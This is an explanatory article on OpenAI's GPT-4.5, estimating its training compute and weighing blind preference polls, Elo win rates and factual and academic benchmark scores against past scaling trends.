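# GPT-4.5 and the measurement of pretraining gains

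## What GPT-4.5 was, and what its version number implied

GPT-4.5 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 27 February 2025 and withdrew from its last users in June 2026. It was the largest model the company had offered up to then, and it continued the strategy OpenAI had followed since the first GPT in 2018 of training bigger networks on more text with more computing power to make them more capable. Many users found little difference between GPT-4.5 and the much cheaper GPT-4o they already had, and some concluded that the strategy had stopped working. Others replied that the improvement was about as large as past trends predicted. Judging between these views requires knowing how much computing power went into GPT-4.5 and the model it is compared with, and how else the two differed.

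### Training stages and training compute

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in making such a model. Developers split a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run the sequences through a neural network. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numerical weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. After trillions of such corrections, the developers have a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them.

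Everything after this is post-training, which includes instruction tuning on example answers, learning from human feedback (training the model on people's choices between answers) and other kinds of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's (2025) system card for GPT-4.5, the testing and safety document released with the model, describes fine-tuning and human-feedback methods similar to those used for GPT-4o, plus new techniques for training a large model on data derived from smaller ones.

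Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Outsiders commonly estimate it in two ways. The first is to multiply the number of parameters active for each token by the number of tokens, and then by 6, because each active parameter takes roughly two operations per token to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. The second is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that does useful training work.

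By convention, training compute includes only the final training run, not the experiments that prepare for it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that until recently most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. GPT-4.5's training compute is therefore nearly equal to its pretraining compute.

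### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) divides progress into two lines of work, "unsupervised learning" and reasoning. "Unsupervised learning" is the company's name for pretraining, because the right answers come from the text itself. Reasoning had produced o1 and o3-mini, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. GPT-4.5 belonged only to the first line. OpenAI claimed that it had broader knowledge, fewer hallucinations (confident false statements), a better grasp of what users want and more "EQ", and concluded, "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities."

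OpenAI was more reserved in the first version of the system card, writing that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI deleted the "frontier" line within hours, for unclear reasons. As the newsletter article *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* pointed out, the company never disclosed the model's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods, so every figure for its size or compute is an inference.

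The price was public, though. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Willison (2025) listed it as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens through the API, which lets developers call the model from their own software. GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, so GPT-4.5 was 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times as expensive for output. It was also slow. Willison waited 112 seconds for a simple drawing of a pelican on a bicycle.

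OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in the API because of its cost. On 14 April 2025, 46 days later, it announced that it would withdraw the model and offered the new GPT-4.1 as a replacement. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model*, a spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 gave similar or better performance "in key areas at a much lower cost". API access ended on 14 July 2025, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. Some paying ChatGPT users kept the model until 27 June 2026, the retirement date given in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

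The short time GPT-4.5 was available is better evidence about the cost of running the model than about the value of pretraining. A model can be clearly better than its predecessor and still not be worth 15 or 30 times the price to most customers.

### A hundredfold per generation

The name "4.5" had a fairly specific meaning to people who knew OpenAI's habits. In a video OpenAI published in April 2025 about the pretraining run, a team member said the company had used "the convention of each major number of GPT as a 100x increment", as transcribed in Glenn Lockwood's notes on the model. These increments multiply, so half a version number corresponds to a factor of 10, the square root of 100, rather than 50.

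Other statements agree with the tenfold figure. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, spoke in the same video of "aiming for another 10x jump". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who tried the model before its release, wrote in notes quoted by Willison that it "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4". Epoch AI likewise gives around 100 times per whole generation as OpenAI's historical practice. These are not three independent measurements, and Karpathy, who had left the company by then, may have inferred the figure from the version number. The machine-written summary in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* describes the goal more vaguely as a model ten times "smarter" than GPT-4, which can't be checked.

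The convention itself can be checked, roughly, against estimates for the earlier models.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the preceding row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2e21 | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 3e23 | about 150 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2e25 | about 70 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 1e26 to 6e26 | about 6 to 28 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | below 1 |

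The notation 2e21 means 2 followed by 21 zeros. The GPT-2 figure is the least certain of the first three, because it depends on a guess at how many times OpenAI trained the model on the same text. The GPT-3 figure is the most certain. That model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3e23 by the parameter method.

In a footnote to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimates GPT-4's training compute in two separate ways and gets about 2e25 FLOP each time. One estimate uses reports of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, and the other uses reports of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for three months at 33% utilisation. The footnote also multiplies GPT-3's compute by 100, but that assumes the size of the increase, which is what is in question here. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives 2.1e25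 for GPT-4, also based on hardware and duration.

So the rule describes what OpenAI did to within a factor of two, on a sample of two steps, but nothing in the theory of scaling favours a factor of 100 over 30 or 300. A company picks the step according to the chips, money and text available to it. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would need some 800,000 of Nvidia's later H100 chips for months, when the Epoch researcher Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in all. Text may be running short too. One of the speakers in Lockwood's transcript said that with GPT-4.5 the team had become "much more data bound" in some respects. GPT-5 then broke the pattern. By the convention it should have taken about 2e27 FLOP, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put its effort into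 post-training a smaller model.

The name therefore implied half a generation. Anyone who expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was expecting an increase of about tenfold to produce the result of a 70-fold increase.

### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

Whether OpenAI really delivered the tenfold increase is a separate matter, and the best outside evidence comes from hardware. In a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 ran on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (the 10th and 90th percentiles in each case). The group bases the chip count on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate. An H100 can do about 1e15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If one assumes 40% utilisation, the two ends of the range are:

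- Low: 40,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 1e15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.2e26 FLOP
- High: 100,000 chips × 14.3 million seconds × 1e15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.7e26 FLOP

That is about 6 to 28 times GPT-4. The ends of this range are less likely than the middle, because they require the chip count and the duration to be both very low or both very high. The geometric midpoint is about 13 times GPT-4, which is consistent with a tenfold increase.

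Both ends of the range fall by about a sixth at the 33% utilisation that tmychow uses for GPT-4. Two other details could raise the estimate. In *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement*, uzyn noted a remark in the launch video that OpenAI had trained the model at low precision. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a run mostly in 8-bit could have used up to twice as many operations. Tootoonchian also said that the compute the team needed "was not available as part of one cluster". If chips outside Arizona contributed, a count from a single site may be too low.

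Epoch AI's list gives a much lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4e25 FLOP, which is three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch based this estimate on benchmark scores rather than hardware. It fitted curves relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knew, then used them to estimate GPT-4.5's compute from its scores. When Epoch tried this method on known models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method is reasonable for a rough catalogue of large models, but using it to judge whether GPT-4.5 scored as well as it should have for its compute is circular, because lower scores would automatically lower the compute estimate.

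In the first system card, OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Efficiency is different from compute, though people often take this statement as confirmation of the tenfold increase in compute. Compute is the number of operations in a training run, efficiency is how much capability the developers get from each operation, and effective compute is the product of the two. If read literally, a tenfold gain in efficiency on top of tenfold compute would increase effective compute a hundredfold. OpenAI did not explain the wording. It may have meant that effective compute had risen tenfold in total, in which case raw compute rose by less, or someone may have chosen the wrong word.

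The ambiguity matters because efficiency improves quickly. If it improves fourfold a year, as tmychow tentatively assumes, the gain over the two years between the releases would be 16-fold, or 160-fold when combined with a tenfold increase in raw compute. That would still be less than a full generation under the convention, because the factor of 100 counts only raw operations and excludes the algorithmic improvements that GPT-3 and GPT-4 also had over the models before them.

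### GPT-4 or GPT-4o

Comparing GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4 of March 2023 would best show the effect of ten times the pretraining compute, but hardly anyone made that comparison. OpenAI's announcement gives scores for GPT-4o and o3-mini but not for the original GPT-4, and most users compared GPT-4.5 with the model they were already using.

GPT-4o was a very different model from GPT-4 despite the name. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated from its speed and price that it had around 200 billion parameters against GPT-4's 1.8 trillion, with a possible error of a factor of two. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, while the original GPT-4 cost $60 and the intermediate GPT-4 Turbo ran at about 55 tokens per second. GPT-4o could still match or beat the larger model because OpenAI had probably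 "overtrained" it, which means training a small network on far more text than would minimize the compute needed to reach that level of ability. OpenAI had probably also distilled it, or trained it to imitate a larger model.

Overtraining also means that a small model can take a lot of compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, a range that includes GPT-4's 2e25. Given the range for GPT-4.5, it could have used anywhere from 2.5 to nearly 60 times as much compute as GPT-4o. So comparing the two measured the effect of a compute increase whose size nobody outside OpenAI knew, and GPT-4o already had the benefit of more than a year of improvements in data and post-training. This was the right comparison for a customer deciding what to pay for in February 2025, but it probably understates the gain from pretraining, since distillation would have given GPT-4o some of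 a larger model's ability without being counted in GPT-4o's own compute.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4, by contrast, overstates the effect of scale, because GPT-4.5 also had later post-training and newer text. Willison noted that its training data ended in October 2023, the same month as GPT-4o's, whereas most of the original GPT-4's ended in September 2021. Comparing the two base models would be cleaner, but OpenAI released neither. GPT-4 is still the better baseline because its compute is known fairly well and because the naming convention behind "4.5" refers to it. The price also looks less extreme against this baseline, since GPT-4.5's output cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-4's.

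Developers could run GPT-4.5 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 side by side in the API for only about four and a half months, until OpenAI shut down GPT-4.5 there in July 2025. OpenAI shut down that version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026.

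## Blind comparisons by human readers

Karpathy ran the best-known blind comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o. He posted his notes on GPT-4.5 on its release day, 27 February 2025, and polled his readers on X. GPT-4o won four of the five questions. By the next morning, one popular AI commentator was calling GPT-4.5 OpenAI's "first big failure", partly because of its results in community tests. Five questions are too few to support that verdict, but they are stronger evidence than the model's defenders allowed.

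### Karpathy's notes and his poll

Karpathy began by recalling a hackathon two years earlier, where he had helped look for concrete prompts on which GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but in the passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy says clear "slam dunk" examples were hard to find. Testing GPT-4.5 felt like the same hackathon again. "Everything is a little bit better and it's awesome," he wrote, but not in ways that were easy to point to. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5*, a long review that collects dozens of first reactions, gives Karpathy's rough figure as 20% better at everything, which was an impression rather than a measurement.

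He did not expect GPT-4.5 to improve much at mathematics or code, where o1 stayed ahead, because OpenAI had given it no reasoning training. TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), which follows his argument closely without naming him, places the gains in creative work, knowledge and analogy, "the EQ jobs rather than IQ jobs". The poll tested only one part of this range, humour.

Karpathy posted one answer from each model to each of five humorous prompts, and readers voted for the answer they preferred. Voters saw the outputs but not the models' names, according to a video review titled *GPT 4.5*. GPT-4.5 was option A on some questions and option B on others, so voters who habitually picked the first answer would not have favoured the same model every time. Karpathy called the opponent "GPT4", but Willison identifies it as GPT-4o, so the poll did not isolate a tenfold difference in compute.

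Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025), an article mostly about the poll's supposed effect on cryptocurrency prices, reports that GPT-4.5 got 56% of the vote on the first question, 43% on the second and 35% on the third. GPT-4o also won the fourth and fifth. TBPN Digest puts GPT-4o's share at about 60% on the questions it won, including one it won two to one. Karpathy had preferred GPT-4.5's answer all five times, according to AI News' *not much happened today* (2025), a digest of posts on X.

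### How much five questions can show

If a thousand people vote on a question, the sampling error is only about three percentage points either way, so there is little doubt that these voters preferred GPT-4o's answer to the third prompt. But for predicting which model would win on a new prompt, the sample size is the number of prompts, which is five regardless of how many people vote.

If voters preferred GPT-4.5 on exactly half of all such prompts, it would win at most one out of five with probability 6/32, or 19%. If they preferred it on 57% of prompts, close to two of the win rates that OpenAI reported, the probability would be 0.43⁵ + 5 × 0.57 × 0.43⁴, or about 11%. At 70%, it would be about 3%. So the result is evidence against a large advantage for GPT-4.5 on humorous prompts, but it barely distinguishes a small advantage from none, because it is only 1.7 times as likely at 50% as at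 57%.

This calculation ignores the margins, which were worse for GPT-4.5 than the count of wins. If GPT-4.5 averaged 40% on the four questions it lost, its average over all five was about 43%. The three known shares have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the standard error for an average over five prompts is about 5 points. The result is therefore 1.5 standard errors from a true average of 50%, which is unremarkable, but nearly three from 57%, which is hard to explain by an unlucky draw of prompts. This estimate is very rough, because it takes a standard deviation from only three numbers, but it suggests that Karpathy's voters really did disagree with OpenAI's testers, at least about jokes.

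Some of the disagreement may come from how Karpathy set up the poll. He picked the prompts, and since he thought GPT-4.5 had done better on every one, his choice should, if anything, have favoured it. He showed only one answer per model, and because language models choose their words partly at random, a second attempt at the same joke might have been much better or worse. Ten answers to each prompt would have distinguished how funny the model usually is from the luck of a single answer. The voters were followers of Karpathy who chose to take part. They had no particular reason to read carefully and were not a representative sample of OpenAI's customers.

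### OpenAI's testers and the Elo scale

OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, ran the same kind of comparison with its own human testers. It reports that they preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of the queries in three categories. The commentator Nathan Labenz, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the 63% figure is for professional queries. OpenAI did not say how many queries or testers there were, so the error margins can't be calculated.

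Mowshowitz wanted to see the test repeated with an "about the same" button. Many everyday requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, and these pull the overall win rate towards 50%, whatever the difference on harder ones. If the two answers were equally good on half the queries and testers picked at random on those, an overall win rate of 57% would mean 64% on the other half, and 63.2% would mean 76%.

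Win rates are easier to compare on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one model wins a fraction p of its comparisons with another, their ratings differ by 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when each model wins half.

| Comparison | Win rate | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, as Labenz recalls it | 70% | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, professional queries | 63.2% | 94 |
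| GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, second category | 57.0% | 49 |
| GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, third category | 56.8% | 48 |
| GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, Karpathy's voters (rough average) | 43% | −49 |

Labenz argued that people underrate a 63% win rate, because even the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 only 70 to 30. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was also half a version number. In Elo terms, GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests was between a third and two thirds as large as GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. But Elo differences add up, so a fair comparison of the two half-steps would also include whatever lead GPT-4o had over the GPT-4 of March 2023. With that added, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 could well have been as big as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

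The usual source of such ratings was Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type their own prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. The operators convert the votes into ratings. Thousands of people supply the prompts, which removes the main weakness of Karpathy's poll. Labenz calculated that if GPT-4.5's gain on professional queries carried over to the Arena, the model would lead by about 75 points. It reached the top of the ranking in early March 2025, but was roughly level with xAI's Grok 3.

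A company can also raise a model's Arena rating by tuning it to please the site's voters, without any more pretraining. This applies to GPT-4o and Grok 3 as much as to GPT-4.5. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Karpathy complained that AI companies had begun to overfit to the Arena by collecting prompts like those its visitors use and even by training on the rankings. He thought the Arena was still "~ok" but losing its value as a signal.

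### Taste and "big model smell"

Karpathy explained the poll result by saying that "high-taste" testers could see things in GPT-4.5's answers that most voters missed, such as a punchier roast or a more sophisticated rhyme scheme. Several people agreed, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who said that ranking models by their writing requires judges who can recognise good writing, and that many can't. The writer Nabeel Qureshi found the difference between the two poems "stark and obvious", and pointed to research in which people often preferred GPT-4's poems to those of great poets. The argument is reasonable up to a point, because a popular vote can rank the worse poem higher.

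Others called this quality "big model smell", a joking term for the impression of breadth, wit and obscure knowledge that heavy users get from very large models. One of them compared GPT-4.5 to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a large model that some people had found smarter in conversation than the smaller and generally more useful Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The economist Tyler Cowen, who was more positive about GPT-4.5 than almost anyone, thought it was an attempt to improve only on aesthetics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had encouraged this view. Fortune quotes him as saying at the launch that the model "won't crush benchmarks" and had a "different kind of intelligence".

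Taste can be used to explain any result, because if voters prefer GPT-4.5, the model is judged better, and if they don't, they are said to lack taste. Mowshowitz warned that taste may come to mean only whatever people with taste prefer. One way to avoid this circularity is to test whether discerning readers choose GPT-4.5 when they don't know which model wrote which answer. Karpathy's five out of five doesn't meet that condition, since he had produced the answers himself and presumably knew.

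Mowshowitz judged the five pairs without trying to work out which model had written what. He preferred GPT-4.5's answer in two of them, and in the other three he thought both answers were bad and picked the slightly less awful one. He called the outcome "a super disappointing result". Yet in the same review he said GPT-4.5 had better taste and aesthetics than other models, called a claim that it writes at the 99th percentile of humans "not crazy" (most people write badly), and mentioned that it was the first model he had asked to help edit a review of itself. Both judgements can be right, because days of conversation bring out things that five short comic pieces don't, but he knew which model he was using when he formed the favourable one.

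Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, gave Karpathy a simpler explanation for the votes, saying that the reason was awkwardness and not taste. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review objected that nobody had needed to appeal to taste after earlier scale-ups. When GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, people quickly found and shared prompts on which the new model did something the old one plainly couldn't, including puzzle-like questions that GPT-3.5 failed and GPT-4 answered correctly. The commenter found the answers in Karpathy's pairs very similar, and bad in much the same way.

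This probably describes something different from Karpathy's memory of the hackathon, which it seems to contradict. A 70% win rate means that the better model is often no better on a typical prompt, so people who try prompts more or less at random will struggle to find a dramatic example, though someone who looks for tricky or obscure questions may find many. People searched for such questions with GPT-4 and found them. GPT-4.5's admirers mostly offered pieces of writing, and other readers disputed that these were better. That is weaker evidence than a list of problems that GPT-4o gets wrong and GPT-4.5 gets right.

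The commenter also offered a less gloomy reading, that perhaps a tenfold difference in compute now feels the way a twofold difference used to. Two models that differ only twofold usually show no clear-cut differences, just a vague advantage for the larger one over many prompts. Another participant blamed the choice of GPT-4o for comparison and expected GPT-4.5's advantage over the original GPT-4 to be obvious. Both suggestions are compatible with steady progress in pretraining, but they also mean that an ordinary user would have trouble noticing it from one release to the next.

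### How post-training affects preference

Even a large and careful vote would not isolate the effect of pretraining, because a reader who chooses between two answers is also choosing between their styles. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a user writes that they are going through a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 replies with a few sympathetic sentences and asks whether the user wants to talk or needs a distraction. The comparison answer lists six pieces of advice. Most people would probably prefer the short reply, but developers can teach a much smaller model to reply briefly and ask a question.

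According to AI News, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued on X that the improvement in "EQ" came from post-training, not the number of parameters, and that GPT-4o and even GPT-3.5 could behave the same way with suitable post-training. OpenAI's account lends him some support. The company credits its new techniques for training on data from smaller models with improving GPT-4.5's "steerability, understanding of nuance, and natural conversation", but it does not say how much of the win rate came from them.

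Post-training may just as well have hurt GPT-4.5. One user quoted by Mowshowitz thought the model "undercooked" because OpenAI had spent far longer refining GPT-4o, while Mowshowitz thought GPT-4o had been refined too much. Either view would mean that the votes understate what the extra pretraining contributed, whereas Narayanan's would mean that they overstate it.

Readers may also vote for the friendlier answer even when the other is more perceptive. In the *GPT 4.5* video, the reviewer told the model that his wife drew blood from his toes with scissors while he slept, and asked how to get better at understanding American humour. GPT-4.5 congratulated him on his honeymoon and only later said that the scissors could be concerning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet objected straight away. The reviewer wrote such prompts to catch the model out and knew which model he was talking to, so they illustrate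 the problem but don't measure how often GPT-4.5 fails in this way.

The effect of style is clearest in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, 2025). Participants held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then decided which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and GPT-4o only 21% of the time. But GPT-4.5 had a prompt telling it to adopt a humanlike persona, and GPT-4o did not. Without that prompt, GPT-4.5's figure fell to 36%. The like-for-like gap between the models was therefore 15 percentage points, less than half of the 37 points that GPT-4.5 gained from the persona prompt.

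## Factual and academic benchmarks set against compute

On tests with fixed answers, a grader checks only whether the model got it right, for example by naming the correct footballer or fixing a bug, so a reader's taste for a warm tone doesn't affect the score. GPT-4.5 did much better on these tests than Karpathy's poll would suggest, especially on factual questions.

### Knowledge and hallucination

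OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a test of 4,326 short questions, such as which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. Each question has a single answer that does not change over time. An automatic grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The first two columns below come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.5, and the third is the remainder.

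| Model | Correct | Wrong (hallucination rate) | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0.0% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3-mini | 15% | 80.3% | 4.7% |

GPT-4.5's lower hallucination rate reflects the same improvement as its higher accuracy, though OpenAI charted the two side by side as if they were separate improvements. GPT-4o answered practically every question and GPT-4.5 declined only about 17, so each model's hallucination rate is almost exactly 100% minus its accuracy. A model that better judged what it didn't know would decline more of the questions it can't answer. Of the questions it did not get right, GPT-4.5 answered 99% wrongly and declined 1%, while o1 answered 83% wrongly and declined 17%.

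On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, GPT-4.5 has 78% accuracy and a 19% hallucination rate, and GPT-4o has 28% and 52%. OpenAI defines these rates loosely. The GPT-4.5 system card describes the test as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers", but if both rates were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100%. They are probably shares of all questions, which would mean that GPT-4.5 left 3% unanswered and GPT-4o left 20%.

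However, the GPT-4o figures are probably wrong. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported 50% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate for GPT-4o, and 28% and 52% for the much smaller GPT-4o mini. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI (2025) listed 28.4% and 52.4% under the heading "GPT 4o-mini" but called the model GPT-4o in the text. The GPT-4.5 card reuses that text almost word for word, so it looks as if someone copied the numbers along with the wrong name. An update could have made GPT-4o worse at the test, but it is unlikely to have matched both of GPT-4o mini's scores exactly.

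With the o1 card's figures as the baseline, GPT-4.5's accuracy was 28 points higher than GPT-4o's instead of 50, and its hallucination rate was 11 points lower instead of 33. That is still a large gain in knowledge, but GPT-4.5 declined only about 14% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 56% for o1. GPT-4.5 gave fewer false answers because it knew more, even though it guessed more readily.

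The 24-point gap in SimpleQA accuracy somewhat overstates the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. OpenAI required that most of the questions make either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, so an unusually large share of them cover things GPT-4o doesn't know. A different model with as much knowledge overall as GPT-4o would probably have scored higher. Nobody has published an estimate of this effect.

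Even so, knowledge is where a large model is hardest to replace. o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 by 50 points on competition mathematics but answered only a quarter as many SimpleQA questions correctly. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Labenz concluded that developers can teach a small model to reason well but need a large one for comprehensive knowledge of the world. Another user thought the best showcase for GPT-4.5 would be a huge set of easy questions about niche topics, which is similar to SimpleQA.

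### Science, mathematics and code

OpenAI put the academic results in an appendix to its announcement. The o3-mini column is for the model at its highest reasoning effort.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
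| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (academic subjects in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 74.4% | 69.1% | not given |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark listed, by between 4 and 27 points. The largest gain, on AIME, is also the least reliable, because one year's AIME has only 30 questions. GPT-4.5's score amounts to 11 correct answers and GPT-4o's to about three. MMMLU is a translation of MMLU, an older test whose usefulness Karpathy thought was "long over", and models that already answer four in five questions correctly have little room to improve on it.

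The coding results are mixed. GPT-4.5 scored far below o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified but three times as high as o3-mini on SWE-Lancer. Scott Wu, who runs the coding-agent company Cognition, reported massive improvements over GPT-4o and o1 on his company's own tests.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, tested GPT-4.5 on tasks closer to practical work. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-4.5's time horizon was about 30 minutes, and METR placed the model between GPT-4o and o1 on its tasks. In these quick experiments, METR had an earlier version of the model for seven days and ran it in software it had tuned for o1, so the finished GPT-4.5 may have been capable of somewhat more.

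### Whether the gain was on trend

Whether these gains were large depends on how much ten times the compute should have raised the scores. Epoch AI tested several dozen models on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and compared the scores with each model's training compute. Above 1e24 FLOP, GPQA scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. MATH scores rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter.

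When GPT-4.5 was released, Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, gave rounder numbers in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that a tenfold increase in compute had so far meant about 10 points on GPQA and 20 on MATH, and that GPT-4.5 was 20 points better than GPT-4o on GPQA and AIME, "but people are just not impressed?" His puzzlement was reasonable, but AIME is harder than MATH, so the same increase in compute need not raise both scores by the same amount. Only the GPQA figures are directly comparable, assuming that OpenAI also used the Diamond questions.

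GPT-4.5 gained 17.8 points over GPT-4o on GPQA, which is within the range the fit predicts when uncertainty about compute is included. The fit predicts a gain of 12 points for a tenfold difference in compute, but outsiders can only place the real difference between these two models somewhere from 2.5 to 60 times, which gives predictions from 5 to 21 points. The difference between two scores on 198 questions also has a sampling error of up to about 5 points.

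The straight line is a simplification, because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape against compute. They rise slowly while a test is too hard for the models, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%, and the curve should be steepest halfway between 25% and 100%, at 62.5%. GPT-4o scored as far below this point as GPT-4.5 scored above it. Most of the models in Epoch's fit scored between 25% and 50%, where the curve is flatter.

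On a logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-shape, an increase in compute that takes one model from 36% to 48%, which is Epoch's 12 points, would take another from 53.6% to 71%. GPT-4.5 scored 71.4%. The match is partly luck, because starting the 12-point step a little lower or higher on the curve gives predictions from 69% to 74%. But the curve can account for the whole excess over 12 points, so the GPQA result is best described as on trend for a tenfold increase in compute, not above it.

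Post-training is harder to account for, because nobody outside OpenAI can separate its effect on the scores. In Epoch's runs, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-4o scored 49%, a gain of 16 points between models that may have used about the same compute. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, scored 42% with a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. Better data and post-training can evidently raise scores as much as a tenfold increase in compute, so even a modest difference in how OpenAI post-trained GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o would change the estimated gain from compute. Newer training text explains little of the gap between those two models, because they share a cut-off date, as Willison noted.

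tmychow tries to get round this by using models that differ in little except compute. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. tmychow assumes that Meta's methods barely improved in that time, fits benchmark scores to pretraining compute across the eight, and extends the fit to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 comes out on the line or above it. A second version, which starts from GPT-4's scores and adds an assumed fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, gives very similar results.

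This is a better design than a fit across dozens of companies' models, but the assumption about Meta's methods is doubtful. Epoch measured 38% on GPQA for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 45% for Llama 3.1 of the same size three months later, with the same estimated compute. Some of that difference is noise, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 used nearly five times as much compute as the 70-billion one and scored only six points higher. The fit also has to be extrapolated to six or seven times the compute of the largest Llama model, and it compares an OpenAI model with a trend drawn from Meta's. If OpenAI had better data or post-training than Meta, GPT-4.5 would land above the line whatever the effect of the extra compute. A reader commented under the post that post-training has become more effective and perhaps more focused on the tests people care about.

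### The argument over new benchmarks

Some people accept that the scores rose but think the gain was smaller than earlier ones. One participant in a discussion under the philosopher Toby Ord's essay on scaling reinforcement learning argued that researchers needed entirely new benchmarks when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, whereas GPT-4.5 had only climbed "about half of one benchmark". The same person argued that if OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 all the post-training improvements made to GPT-4 since 2023, the extra compute had added little, and if it hadn't, the company must not have thought its most expensive model worth the effort.

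The reply was that GPT-4.5 had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, so pretraining was still producing gains at the old rate. On this view, it made sense for OpenAI to spend its next dollar on reasoning training only because gains there were cheaper.

"Half of one benchmark" is a fair description of the gain on GPQA, where the rise from GPT-4's 33% to GPT-4.5's 71.4% covers about half the distance between guessing and a perfect score. The SWE-bench comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. If GPT-4 scored a tenth of GPT-4.5's 38%, then GPT-4o, at 30.7%, had already made nearly four fifths of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, perhaps with no more compute than GPT-4. Ratios also make gains look larger when the starting score is near zero.

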